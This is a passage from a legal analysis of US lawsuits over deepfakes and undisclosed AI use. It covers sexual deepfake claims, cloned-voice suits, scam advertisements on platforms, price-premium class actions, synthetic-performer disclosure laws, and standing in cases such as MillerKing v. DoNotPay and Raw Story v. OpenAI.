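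The weak point of this claim is proving that the defendant benefited from using the likeness. A freelancer who posts a fake nude for fun is not selling anything, so statutes limited to advertising or trade will not cover him. Doe argues that xAI used her likeness to sell Grok. xAI can answer that it never put her in an advertisement and that a user picked her photo.

To prove intentional infliction of emotional distress, the cardiologist must show extreme and outrageous conduct, intent to cause severe distress or reckless disregard of that risk, and severe distress. A fake supplement advertisement is probably not outrageous enough, but the naked clip probably is. The label does little to help the freelancer, because her distress didn't depend on being deceived, as she knew from the start that the clip was fake.

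| Claim | "AI-generated" label on the advertisement | Same label on the naked clip |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Weakens it, unless viewers think she agreed | Probably defeats it |
| False light | Weakens it, unless viewers think she agreed | Probably defeats it |
| Appropriation or right of publicity | No difference to liability, may reduce damages | No difference, but the claim often fails without a commercial use |
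| Emotional distress | Claim is weak with or without it | Little difference if she is a private person |

Public figures have a harder time recovering damages for emotional distress. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. It carried a small-print disclaimer saying it was not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have believed the advertisement, but awarded him damages for distress. The Supreme Court reversed that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover for distress over such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact, made with knowledge of the falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth.

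Someone who posts a labeled sexual deepfake of a celebrity could cite *Falwell* and argue that the label removed the false statement. The celebrity could answer that the Court was protecting satire about a public figure, whereas a realistic nude makes no comment on anything. The celebrity's argument seems stronger, and state courts, including Minnesota's highest court in 2020, have already upheld bans on sharing real intimate images without consent. But those cases do not settle what happens when the viewer knows that the image is fake.

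### When everyone knows the picture is fake

Doe's account describes both kinds of harm. The picture had no marking to show that Grok had made it. She panicked that people would think she had taken it herself, feared that her employer would see it, and spent part of her lost time telling people where it came from. A visible label would have spared her much of that. It would not have relieved her disgust at the thought of what the user who requested the picture was doing with it, or her fear that he would ask for a nude one next.

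Even without a mark on the image, viewers on X could see that the post came from Grok's account. The account name served as a label, but only until someone saved the picture and posted it elsewhere. Kohls's parody title was lost in much the same way.

The verdict for the rapper Megan Thee Stallion is the clearest example so far of a court compensating harm that a label does not prevent. Megan, whose legal name is Megan Pete, sued the blogger Milagro Cooper, who had sided with the man convicted of shooting her. Cooper had not made the pornographic deepfake of Megan, but she had "liked" it on X and encouraged her followers to look at her likes.

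On December 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Cooper liable for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and promoting an altered sexual depiction, which a Florida statute forbids, and awarded $75,000. The defamation claim mostly concerned other things Cooper had said about the plaintiff, and that part of the award conflicted with a Florida rule that requires plaintiffs to notify media defendants before suing.

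Under the Florida statute, a disclaimer telling viewers that the depicted person did not take part is no defense to the crime. The depicted person's right to sue rests on the same ban, and she can recover $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater. The legislators evidently thought that labeling such a video does not undo the injury, and they were surely right. Even if Megan's audience had known that the woman in the video was not her, the video would still have used her face for other people's sexual entertainment.

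In June 2026 more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school in Pennsylvania, along with AI companies they have not yet been able to identify, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. They say the school did nothing while male students used AI to make hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 girls. The boys knew the images were fake, and the girls' claim against the school is that it failed to protect them from their classmates.

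A lifestyle influencer who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY is suing it. She says the company used AI to make a deepfake of her and posted a video in which she appears partially nude, according to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*. Because EBY was selling underwear, she does not have Doe's difficulty in showing a commercial use. A label would have stopped her followers from thinking that she had undressed for the camera, but it would not have substituted for her consent. The parties will probably dispute how much the ambassador agreement allowed.

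### When people believe the fake

Eric Eiswert suffered the opposite kind of injury. In January 2024 a recording circulated in which Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish families. An Instagram account spread it widely. Eiswert said it was fake. The school system removed him from the building while it investigated, angry calls poured in, and he and his family received threats.

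In April 2024 police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and accused him of making the recording with AI. Eiswert had been looking into payments Darien had arranged and had raised problems with his work. Experts who analyzed the recording had found signs of AI generation and editing. A year later Darien entered an Alford plea, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, to a misdemeanor charge of disrupting school operations. That offense does not depend on the use of AI. He received four months in jail.

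Eiswert was harmed only because people believed he had said those things. If the recording had opened with a statement that it was made with AI, he would have had little to sue over. His defamation claim against the person who made it is about as strong as a defamation claim can be, because an accusation of bigotry is ruinous for a school principal and the maker knew it was false. But Eiswert would probably collect little, since the maker, a former athletic director with a criminal conviction, is unlikely to have much money.

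Eiswert also sued the school system over its hiring of Darien and its handling of the incident. Section 230 will usually protect the people who only shared the recording.

Whoever made the fake would have ignored a duty to label it, but a machine-readable mark from the voice software might have helped Eiswert. If the mark had survived editing and reposting, the school system could have checked the recording within hours instead of waiting months. That would have shortened the harm but not prevented it, because the threats began almost at once.

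### Cloned voices and the customers who paid for them

Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say that Lovo, a company that sells AI voices, cloned their voices and sold the clones to subscribers under invented names. Their injury does not depend on sexual exposure or a false accusation. Anonymous clients on the freelancing site Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings. The clients told Lehrman that his voice was for academic research and Sage that hers was for test scripts for radio advertisements, but they were working for Lovo. In 2023 Lehrman heard a podcast in which a chatbot spoke with what sounded like his voice.

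In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss *Lehrman v. Lovo*. He let several claims go ahead:

- Breach of contract, because Lovo's agents had promised to limit how they would use the recordings.
- New York's civil rights law, the state's version of the right of publicity, which forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Oetken read it as covering a digital clone.
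- New York's two main consumer-protection statutes, one on deceptive business practices and one on false advertising.

The judge dismissed the federal trademark claims because the voices were the product Lovo sold and did not identify its source. He also dismissed the fraud claim and most of the copyright claims.

The consumer-protection claims survived, which is surprising because Lehrman and Sage never bought anything from Lovo. New York's statute on deceptive practices lets "any person" injured by a violation sue. The plaintiff must show that the conduct was aimed at consumers, was misleading in a way that mattered, and caused the injury. Lovo had told its subscribers that they could use the voices commercially, but the actors say it had no right to license them. So the actors lost work and control of their voices even though the subscribers were the ones misled.

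An AI label would not have helped Lehrman and Sage. Lovo's subscribers knew they were buying AI voices, but they did not know that Lovo had cloned the voices without the speakers' consent.

The reasoning is still useful to depicted people when the missing label is itself the deception. If the cardiologist practices in New York, she could argue that the supplement company misled consumers by hiding its use of AI and that she lost patients as a result. Unlike a fraud plaintiff, she would not need to have believed the clip, but her injury would have to be her own, not one that derives from harm to the buyers. The statutes set minimum awards of $50 for deceptive practices and $500 for false advertising, with higher sums for willful violations. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so the actors still had to prove their allegations.

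### The federal statutes on intimate images

Congress has passed two laws that bear on sexual deepfakes, and only one of them lets the victim sue. Since October 2022, victims have been able to sue in federal court when someone shares their intimate images without consent, and can recover either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. Congress wrote that law with real photographs and videos in mind, and it does not mention AI. It covers a "visual depiction" of an identifiable person. A victim can argue that this includes a realistic fake, but a defendant will say that the body in a fake belongs to nobody. The image must also show nudity or explicit sexual conduct, so the law does not cover a bikini picture like Doe's.

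The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, does cover AI fakes. It criminalizes publishing an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent if the publisher means to cause harm or does cause it, and it has broader rules for minors. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, and the act gives victims no right to sue. X took three days to remove Doe's picture, but the deadline was not yet in force, and the act probably would not cover a bikini image either.

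The act also leaves unclear whether it covers fake nudes labeled as AI-generated. A digital forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic image to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. Someone who stamps "AI-generated" across a fake nude could argue that nobody would mistake it for a real one. A prosecutor would answer that the test concerns the realism of the picture, not the caption. If the publisher's argument succeeded, a label would protect the publisher but do almost nothing for the woman depicted.

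The DEFIANCE Act would close both gaps by letting victims of sexually explicit AI fakes sue in federal court. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), but it still needs the House's approval and the president's signature. The version the Senate passed in 2024 covered forgeries even if a label or the context showed that they were not authentic, and Florida's law likewise makes no exception for labeled fakes.

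Children already have a stronger federal claim. Victims of child sexual abuse material can sue for a fixed $150,000, and the federal definition includes altered images that make an identifiable minor appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The Tennessee teenagers and the woman whose father used Grok would not have to show that anyone believed the images were real. They would still have to connect xAI, not only the person who typed the request, to a criminal violation, which generally requires proof that the company acted knowingly.

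## Deepfake scams and undisclosed AI in products: suits by people who lost money

People who lost money can prove an injury more easily than anyone else in these disputes, because a bank statement shows the loss and its amount. Victims of deepfake scams therefore rarely fail on standing, but they struggle to find a defendant who can pay. Buyers who later learn that a product or an advertisement involved AI know who the seller is but have difficulty explaining what they lost.

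### A penny stock and a famous investor

The share price of China Liberal Education Holdings (CLEU), a small company, collapsed in late January 2025. The *Bouck v. Meta Second Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that fraudsters told victims to buy CLEU shares at specified prices while accomplices holding 240 million secretly issued shares entered sell orders at the same prices. On January 30, according to the complaint, investors learned that there were nearly ten times as many shares as they had thought. The plaintiffs estimate that they and the other victims lost more than $300 million.

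In what appears to be the same case, investors say they clicked on ads in which Kevin O'Leary, of the television show *Shark Tank*, and a senior Bank of America strategist promoted a private investment. The investors say the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026).

A label identifying O'Leary as AI-generated would probably have deterred most of these investors, but no fraudster will add one. A machine-readable mark embedded by Meta's own AI generator could be more useful, because Meta could check for it before running an ad showing a celebrity's face.

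The victims have a strong fraud claim against the scammers, who lied to them and took their money. But even victims who win a judgment will seldom collect it, because scammers use false names, often live abroad and move money quickly. In the $25.6 million video-call fraud in Hong Kong, an employee of the engineering firm Arup made 15 transfers to five bank accounts before checking with head office. Prosecutors have more power to seize the money. In the CLEU case, they charged seven people in 2025 and seized about $214 million, far more than any private plaintiff has recovered.

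### Holding a platform to its own promises

*Calise v. Meta* is the leading test of whether Section 230 bars victims of scam ads from suing platforms, though it does not involve deepfakes. Christopher Calise of Oregon lost about $49 trying to buy a car-engine assembly kit advertised on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. He and other users sued Meta in 2021. One of the others had paid for a *Nightmare Before Christmas* cuckoo clock and received something inferior. Another had agreed to swap a Mazda for a Toyota, but the other party stole the Mazda.

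In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 bars users' claims against Meta such as negligence, but not their claim that it broke its contract with them. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Jain and Wiley, 2026), written for consumer groups supporting the users, quotes the court's central reasoning that if Meta promised to act against scam ads, it took on a duty "separate from its status as a publisher."

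Facebook's terms said Meta would "take appropriate action" when it learned of harmful content, and its community standards said it removes content that defrauds people. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White treated both statements as promises and let the contract claim go ahead. The plaintiffs say Meta seeks out scam advertisers, tells employees to ignore known scam accounts and lets banned scammers return. White also refused to enforce a clause limiting how much Meta could owe, because it would have left users with no reason to sue.

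Goldman sharply criticizes the ruling in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*. He doubts that Meta promised anything, since the wording could equally describe what Meta reserves the right to do to users who break its rules. He also asks who decides what is appropriate. Facebook did remove the advertiser that Calise complained about, but the advertiser came back under another name. Since any platform that lets people place their own ads will carry some scams, Goldman fears that Facebook could become liable for every scam ad it runs.

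That worry is fair for a scam nobody has reported, but weaker when the platform knows about an ad and keeps taking money for it, as the plaintiffs allege. Meta's appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in September 2026, when the company argued that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Even if the users win, Meta could delete the promises from its terms.

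The woman who paid $79 for heart capsules could use the same theory against the platform that carried the fake cardiologist's clip. She would have to show that the platform knew about the clip before she bought the capsules, for example because the hospital had reported it. If the platform's terms promised to label AI content, she could also argue that it broke that promise.

### When the platform's AI helped make the ad

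Victims can also argue that the platform helped create the fake, as Jane Doe does in her suit against xAI. Two rulings reported in March 2026 depended on this argument. In the penny-stock case, a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because the investors had sufficiently alleged that the scammers used Meta's AI tools. In another suit, over ads that impersonated financial professionals, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims for now because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*).

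But Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that on June 11 a judge dismissed what again seems to be the investors' suit because federal securities law barred their state-law claims. The statute is almost certainly the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which stops large groups from suing together under state law over lies connected with nationally traded shares. It does not stop an investor from suing alone, and it would not affect buyers of capsules, but it prevents state-law class actions by victims of one of the most expensive kinds of deepfake scam.

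Other victims have lost on Section 230 grounds. In September 2026 a California federal judge dismissed a suit against Google over cryptocurrency apps used for "pig butchering," in which a scammer befriends the victim and coaxes them into ever larger investments. The plaintiffs said Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe. The judge gave them a chance to amend the complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). So far, victims seem to do better in court with a specific promise in a contract than with a company's general claim about safety.

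### Banks

A scam victim can find her bank more easily than the scammer, but American law protects the bank when she sent the money herself. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from *unauthorized* transfers, such as a thief's use of a stolen card. If a deepfake persuades a customer to send money, the bank will say that she authorized the payment.

Businesses that send wire transfers have a similar problem. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), scammers posing as a supplier by email gave a company new bank details, and it sent them more than $550,000. The name on the payments did not match the name on the account, but the Fourth Circuit overturned a judgment for the company because the credit union did not actually know about the mismatch. The same analysis would apply if the scammers had used a cloned voice on the phone.

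In Britain, by contrast, banks have since October 2024 had to reimburse most consumers tricked into sending domestic payments, up to £85,000 per claim. Victims don't have to show how the trick worked, so it doesn't matter whether the scammer used AI.

### A false label and a working lock

Buyers who received a real product still need to show that they lost money. The key California decision is *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), which involved locks.

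Kwikset sold locksets labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained screws or pins from Taiwan or parts assembled in Mexico. James Benson sued under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Voters had narrowed both laws in 2004, after some lawyers used them to pressure small businesses into settlements without having an injured client. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" because of the violation. Kwikset argued that its customers had lost nothing, because the locks they paid for worked.

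The California Supreme Court disagreed, five to two. Justice Kathryn Werdegar wrote that a buyer who relies on a false label, and would not otherwise have bought the product, has paid more than he would have been willing to pay for what he got, and that the difference is an economic injury. A shopper who keeps kosher and buys falsely labeled meat has lost money in this sense, even if the meat is perfectly good. Justice Ming Chin dissented, writing that the majority was undoing the limit voters had imposed.

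*Kwikset* would cover a shop that sells AI-generated pictures as hand-painted. It also helps the buyer of the heart capsules, whose fraud claim failed because she could not prove that the company lied or was reckless. California's unfair competition law does not require that proof. She only has to show that the ad was likely to deceive people, that she relied on it, and that she lost money as a result. Private plaintiffs can get restitution under this law but not damages, so she would recover the $79 minus whatever the capsules were worth.

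### When the seller says nothing

Suppose the shop sells a picture without ever calling it "hand-painted," and the buyer assumes a person made it. Her claim is much harder because she has no false label to point to.

Sellers have no general duty to tell customers everything they might want to know. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), a chocolate buyer said he would not have paid as much if the wrapper had disclosed that some of the cocoa came from farms using child labor. The Ninth Circuit held that Mars had no duty to disclose this, because it did not affect the chocolate's central function. A shop selling unlabeled AI prints could likewise argue that AI authorship does not affect how a print works as decoration. The buyer's best answer is that authorship is a large part of what people pay for in art. That argument works for a painting or a memoir but is weak for the drawing on a cereal box.

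A seller must disclose its use of AI when silence would make something else it has said misleading. If a shop's website has a page about "our illustrators," for example, leaving out the AI is a half-truth. Most buyers will need a statement like this to have a realistic claim.

Federal courts may also question whether a seller injures buyers by staying silent. In *McGee v. S-L Snacks* (2020), Jacquelyn McGee sued over popcorn that contained trans fat, which the label listed, saying she had assumed the popcorn was safe. The Ninth Circuit held that her assumptions were not part of the bargain and denied her standing on that theory. The print buyer can distinguish the case because the shop never disclosed the AI, but she also paid on an assumption.

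She must then show that the fact was material, meaning a reasonable buyer would have cared about it. Duarte (2026), in *ICYMI*, estimates that AI featured in roughly a quarter of the commercials at the 2026 Super Bowl, with almost no on-screen disclosure. An advertiser could use this figure to argue that viewers now expect AI in commercials. A plaintiff could answer that viewers cannot object to AI use that nobody discloses to them.

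Finally, she must prove that she relied on the omission. In *Daniel v. Ford Motor Co.* (2015), the Ninth Circuit allowed plaintiffs to do this by showing that they would have seen a disclosure and acted differently. This is easier for a buyer who read the whole listing than for one who bought from a thumbnail on her phone and might not have noticed a label.

### Grammarly's "experts" and other disputes

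One of the best-known AI suits of 2026 was brought by a writer whose name a product used, not by a buyer. In August 2025 the writing software Grammarly added Expert Review, a tool for subscribers paying $12 a month. It put the names of well-known writers, including Stephen King and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, on comments about subscribers' drafts. Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman Platform, in federal court in Manhattan on March 11, 2026.

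Her *Class Action Complaint* says that nobody asked her permission and that she learned about the tool from another journalist's report. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, a group she estimates at hundreds of people. She claims violations of the right of publicity under California and New York law, and unjust enrichment. No subscriber is a plaintiff. Grammarly has since withdrawn the tool, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*.

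Subscribers might have had a claim too. Angwin alleges that Grammarly designed the tool so that customers would think the experts had given the feedback, or were at least associated with it. A subscriber could reasonably have thought that Stephen King had approved the advice, and might have paid extra for that, though few people paying $12 a month can have believed he was reading their essays. To correct the belief that the experts had approved the advice, Grammarly would have had to say that they had nothing to do with it, not just that AI wrote the comments.

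A health insurance case involves much larger losses. The family of Gene Lokken, an elderly man with a broken leg, paid about $150,000 for his nursing care after UnitedHealth stopped covering it. His estate says the insurer relied on an algorithm, although it had stated in its policy documents that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides coverage.

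The Lokken case, like *Calise*, rests on a promise. Buyers who were promised nothing may not get to court. In 2025 Ella Stapleton, a business student at Northeastern University, discovered that a professor who restricted students' use of ChatGPT had used it to prepare course materials. She asked for about $8,000 of her tuition back, and the university refused.

It is unclear how many smaller suits there have been over failure to disclose AI alone, because buyers can file them in any state's courts and class actions often settle early. Plaintiffs do better when the seller has said something false. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge found it plausible that Anthropic's advertising had misled people about how much use they would get from the top subscriptions to its chatbot, Claude. The judge narrowed the proposed class action but let it continue (Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight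 Over Claude Usage Rates*). Those buyers knew they were paying for AI and are suing over how much of it they got.

### Advertisements with people who don't exist

New York and California have passed laws requiring disclosure of AI in one common case, when an advertisement includes an AI-generated person, which both laws call a synthetic performer. Protecting actors' jobs was a large part of the motive. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the biggest supporter of New York's law (Huamani, 2026, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*), and it sponsored California's bill, SB 1050. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill at the union's headquarters on September 16, 2026 (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*).

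| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | June 9, 2026 | January 1, 2027, the usual date for new laws |
| Who must disclose | Advertisers who know the ad has a synthetic performer | Anyone who creates the ad and has it published |
| Audio-only ads | Exempt | Covered |
| Wording | Conspicuous, no set words | Similar to "no human performer is depicted" |
| Sanction | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation | Remedies of the false advertising and unfair competition laws |
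| Who enforces | Probably the attorney general | Public lawyers, and buyers who lost money |

California requires the notice only when the performer is prominent, for example because it demonstrates the product or narrates the ad. Both states exempt AI translation of a human performer. They also exempt ads for films, games and similar works if the ad uses the synthetic performer in the same way the work does.

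Neither law covers the cardiologist's clip, because both limit "synthetic performer" to a figure who is not recognizable as any identifiable person (GovBuddy, *SB 1050*, 2026; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025). If the supplement company had invented a doctor instead of copying a real one, it would have owed viewers a notice in both states. The laws fill a gap, since an invented doctor, unlike a real one, cannot sue over her likeness. But they leave the buyer of the capsules without a labeling claim when the fake shows someone real.

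New York's statute gives buyers no express right to sue. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* concludes that enforcement would likely fall to the attorney general or another state authority. The statute doesn't change the deceptive-practices law that the voice actors used against Lovo, so a buyer could still try suing under that law.

California's SB 1050 gives private plaintiffs a stronger claim. It treats a missing notice as false advertising, and people can enforce it through the unfair competition law. This helps with two of the weaknesses in a claim based on silence, which are proving a duty to disclose and proving that the missing information was material. The statute creates the duty, and the legislature declared that consumers have "a substantial interest" in the information. In *Kwikset*, the court treated a specific ban on false "Made in U.S.A." labels as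 a sign that the subject was material to buyers, and a judge could read SB 1050 the same way.

TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies opposed the bill in a *Floor Alert* (2026), warning of frivolous suits over whether a notice was clear enough. They wanted only the attorney general to enforce it, with 30 days to fix an ad before any action. Small advertisers have reason to worry, because settling a weak claim can cost less than fighting it. But only people who lost money can sue, which excludes most potential plaintiffs, such as someone who watched an unlabeled ad and bought nothing.

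Even a buyer will often struggle to show that she lost money because an ad didn't disclose its use of AI. If the ad shows a synthetic woman smiling as she drinks orange juice, the buyer gets the same juice she would have if the ad had used an actress. But if a synthetic "customer" says that a cream cured her eczema, the buyer can credibly say that she wouldn't have bought the cream had she known the customer didn't exist.

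### Ten dollars each

Suppose an online shop sells 10,000 copies of a print for $40 each. The listing says the shop's own illustrators drew it, but AI generated the image. The print would have been worth $30 to its buyers if it had been labeled honestly. Lawyers call the extra $10 a price premium. Each buyer can recover $10 rather than $40, because she still has a print worth $30.

A buyer who lost $10 has little reason to sue alone. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour bills that much in ninety seconds, and the filing fee in a California small claims court is higher. If 10,000 such buyers sue as a class, they can claim $100,000. If their lawyers take a third, each buyer is left with about $6.67, before the cost of expert witnesses. Even a class action is worth bringing mainly because another California statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, requires a losing seller to pay the buyers' legal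 fees.

The experts' job is to prove the $10. They usually run a survey in which people choose between prints with different prices and labels, then use the choices to calculate how much the label is worth. Without such evidence, a court may refuse to award the money. In *Colgan v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2006), buyers proved that the company had falsely labeled its tools "Made in U.S.A.," but a California appeals court threw out their restitution because no expert had put a dollar value on the label.

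The survey should measure how a label would affect the market price, not each buyer's opinion of AI. Some of the 10,000 buyers would have paid $40 for a labeled print. If the shop could have charged only $30 for one, those people overpaid as well, and the whole class has the same $10 injury. If the label would not have changed the price, only the buyers who object to AI have a claim, and the shop can insist that they be identified. In federal court that could defeat the class action, since every member needs an injury to recover damages.

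Minimum awards set by law can make small losses worth suing over. New York's two consumer-protection statutes set minimums of $50 and $500, so 10,000 buyers there could together ask for $5.5 million. New York courts generally do not allow class actions for minimum awards, but federal courts do, and they can hear many class actions under state law when more than $5 million is at stake.

A judge might not award that much. In *Montera v. Premier Nutrition*, a jury found that New Yorkers had lost about $1.5 million on Joint Juice, a drink falsely advertised as relieving joint pain. Statutory damages of $550 for each of the 166,249 packages sold would have come to $91 million. The trial judge cut the award to $50 a package, about $8.3 million, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit sent that figure back for reconsideration. At the same rate, the print shop would owe its customers $500,000, five times what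 they lost.

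## DoNotPay and Raw Story: suits by competitors and creators

A shop that passes off AI prints as hand-drawn overcharges its buyers and may also take customers from illustrators who do draw by hand. The illustrators' losses are harder to prove than the buyers' because they depend on the choices of shoppers the illustrators never meet. In *MillerKing v. DoNotPay*, a law firm complained that a company had misdescribed an AI product. In *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, two news publishers complained that a company had removed authors' names from their articles. Neither suit was about a missing AI label, but both plaintiffs had to show how the misdescription or the missing names had harmed them, and at first both failed.

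### A law firm against a robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "The World's First Robot Lawyer." For $36 every two months, customers could generate contracts, demand letters and appeals against traffic tickets. The company had no license to practice law. MillerKing, an Illinois firm of six lawyers, sued in March 2023 on behalf of every law firm in the United States. The firm relied mainly on the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, and said that DoNotPay's claims were diverting clients and eroding the goodwill of real lawyers.

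In *MillerKing, LLC v. DoNotPay, Inc.*, Chief Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the Southern District of Illinois dismissed the law firm's suit in November 2023 because the firm had no concrete injury under *TransUnion*. She took the firm's allegations as true, including that DoNotPay had about 250,000 subscribers by June 2021. But MillerKing had not alleged any lost revenue or extra spending, or identified a client who had left, thought about leaving, or even heard of DoNotPay. It also had not claimed that people who used the service to fight parking tickets would otherwise have consulted a law firm. That omission matters because few people would pay a lawyer to contest a parking ticket.

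The claim about reputation failed in the same way. MillerKing described unhappy customers whose tickets DoNotPay had not contested or whose documents it had botched, but gave no example of anyone blaming MillerKing, or lawyers in general, for these failures.

### What a competitor must show

Under the Lanham Act, anyone "likely to be damaged" by a false or misleading statement of fact in advertising can sue. Read literally, that covers almost everybody, but the Supreme Court interpreted it more narrowly in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014).

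Lexmark gave customers 20% off toner cartridges if they agreed to return the empties, and fitted each one with a chip that disabled it when the toner ran out. Static Control made chips that let other companies refill the cartridges. It accused Lexmark of misleading customers into thinking they were legally bound to return the empties, and of telling the refilling companies that Static Control's products were illegal.

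Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that a plaintiff must have a commercial interest in its reputation or sales, and that the injury must flow directly from the deception. Usually the injury is that deceived customers took their business elsewhere. The first requirement rules out ordinary consumers, so the buyer of the heart capsules cannot sue under the Lanham Act. The second rules out people harmed only indirectly. If false advertising ruins a shop, the shop can sue, but its landlord cannot sue over the unpaid rent. Static Control met both requirements even though it did not compete directly with Lexmark.

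MillerKing argued that a direct competitor's lost sales can be inferred from the false advertising itself. Some judges do infer this. In a 2023 case about two nearly identical collagen supplements, a federal judge in Illinois accepted that false claims for one product would reduce sales of the other. Rosenstengel thought MillerKing was relying on rulings about the requirements of the Lanham Act, not those of Article III. She also found the two businesses too different, because MillerKing's lawyers appear in court and sign documents. DoNotPay had made the same argument, telling the court that it could not "offer advice," although according to the complaint it had promised its customers the "best advice."

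MillerKing's difficulty in showing lost clients is understandable, since a law firm rarely learns who decided not to call it. But inferring lost sales from false advertising is safest in a market with two sellers and weak in one with many thousands, like the market for legal help. DoNotPay's rapid growth did not help MillerKing's case either, because the appeals court above Rosenstengel had held that a defendant's gain does not by itself prove a plaintiff's loss.

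MillerKing could probably have kept the case alive with simple evidence of harm, though winning would have taken more. It could have found a person who asked it for a quote and then used DoNotPay, or shown that inquiries about traffic cases fell after DoNotPay began advertising in Illinois. A bill for advertisements answering DoNotPay's claims might also have been enough, as might a client who had grown wary of lawyers after a bad experience with DoNotPay. Rosenstengel gave the firm a month to amend its complaint.

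The Federal Trade Commission did not have to meet this requirement when it accused DoNotPay in 2024 of never testing whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. MillerKing had asked the court for a remedy similar to the warning, a corrective advertising campaign.

A missing AI label is also hard to sue over under the Lanham Act, which covers false or misleading statements but seldom omissions. The supplement company's rival could still sue over the cardiologist's clip because the endorsement in it is false. Its best evidence would be order figures, such as a fall from 400 to 250 orders a week in the two weeks after the clip appeared, and a few customers who say the doctor changed their minds. If the clip had shown a synthetic family enjoying breakfast, with no claim about the product, the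 rival would have almost no grounds to sue. German law is more favorable to competitors, who can seek an injunction without proving a lost sale.

### Stripping the byline from an article

Since 1998, Section 1202 of the U.S. Digital Millennium Copyright Act has forbidden intentionally removing "copyright management information" from a work, such as its title, its author's name, the copyright notice or the terms of use. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes the provision as a way to keep internet users aware of the terms attached to a work. A byline names a human source while an AI label discloses a machine, but both tell a reader where something came from.

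The person who removes the information must also know, or have reason to know, that removing it will help someone infringe copyright or conceal an infringement. Victims can collect $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so removing the information from a thousand articles would lead to at least $2.5 million in damages.

Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites that had published more than 400,000 articles between them, sued OpenAI in February 2024. They said ChatGPT's training data included thousands of their articles without author, title or copyright notice. Crouch (2024) points out in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* that they did not accuse OpenAI of copyright infringement. An infringement suit over an American work generally requires registration with the Copyright Office, and a site that publishes dozens of articles a day may not have registered them. Most courts do not require registration for a section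 1202 claim like theirs.

In November 2024, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* The publishers compared their injury to interference with property. McMahon replied that section 1202 does not give owners control over copying, because OpenAI could have reproduced every article without violating that section if it had left the bylines in place. Congress meant the provision to prevent fraud and misinformation in the electronic marketplace. The publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT gave anyone a copy of their work without its byline, so they had identified no one who was misinformed. Their stripped articles resembled the insulting letter that Kavanaugh described in *TransUnion*, which harms no one if it stays in a desk drawer.

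The publishers also wanted an injunction because ChatGPT might reproduce their articles in future. OpenAI accepted that this would resemble harms courts have long recognized. But McMahon thought the risk was remote because ChatGPT draws on so much text. The publishers' figures on plagiarism came from an earlier version of ChatGPT.

She concluded that the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying, and that section 1202 does not address that harm. This seems largely right about what publishers want, but it does not follow that they have no injury, as other judges soon said.

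### The judges who disagreed

In the same month and courthouse, Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept, another news site, proceed with a similar claim, and he explained why in February 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025), Rakoff accepted that the right The Intercept asserted was fairly new. But he thought the injury was the same kind that courts have long recognized in copyright suits, because that right and copyright both give people a reason to create.

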